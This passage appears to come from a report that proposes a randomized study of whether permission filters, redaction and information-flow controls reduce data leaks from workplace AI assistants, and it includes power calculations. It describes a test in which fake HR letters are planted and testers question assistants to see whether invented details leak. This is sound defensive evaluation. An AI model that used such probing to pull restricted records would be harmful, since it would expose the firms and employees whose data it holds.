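None of these studies examines LLM systems separately. Marsh McLennan's claims data end in 2021, before most firms connected language models to their files, and the phishing trial tested resistance to emails. The studies support monitoring and limited administrator rights as general security measures, but they do not measure whether permission filters, redaction or information-flow control reduce leaks from an assistant.

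### A study that could settle the question

The simplest design would randomly assign a control to some firms and count breaches a year later, but it would need an enormous number of firms. To detect a fall from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

firms. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* uses a breach frequency of about 1.5% for information firms, from older data. If 21% of breaches involve AI, as in IBM's 2026 sample, the rate of AI breaches is about 0.3% a year. Detecting a control that halves it would take about 15,000 firms in each group.

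With planted records, the study could be far smaller, because researchers could create many chances for a leak instead of waiting for rare ones. They could place 30 fake HR letters in each firm's files and have testers question the assistant about them, as in the example firm's test. The main outcome would be the share of letters from which any invented fact reached a person, tool, log or outside provider not meant to have it. Testers would check every firm for leaks in the same way, so firms with better logs would not look worse.

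Suppose the control cuts that share from 20% to 10%. By the same formula, about 200 letters per group would be enough if every result were independent. But letters in the same firm tend to leak together, because one wrong setting exposes them all. With a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same firm, the study needs 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7 times as many letters, which is about 64 firms in each group. The 0.3 is a guess that a small pilot study could replace with an estimate.

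Researchers cannot ethically ask a comparison group of firms to switch off permission checks on real HR files. They can test additions to those checks, such as redaction of retrieved passages or the permitted-flow rule, while the comparison firms keep their usual protection. Those firms would get the addition six months later, which gives them a reason to join the study. Vendors often release updates to customers in stages, so a vendor could easily choose the order at random.

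The researchers should keep each firm in its assigned group even if its staff install the control badly. A filter that works only when an expert configures it will protect few firms, and excluding the firms that installed it badly would hide this. The researchers should also record how many ordinary tasks staff complete.

Someone other than the vendor should run the tests and publish the plan in advance. An insurer would be a good partner, because it could follow the same firms' claims for several years and check whether those that leaked fewer planted letters also had fewer real breaches.
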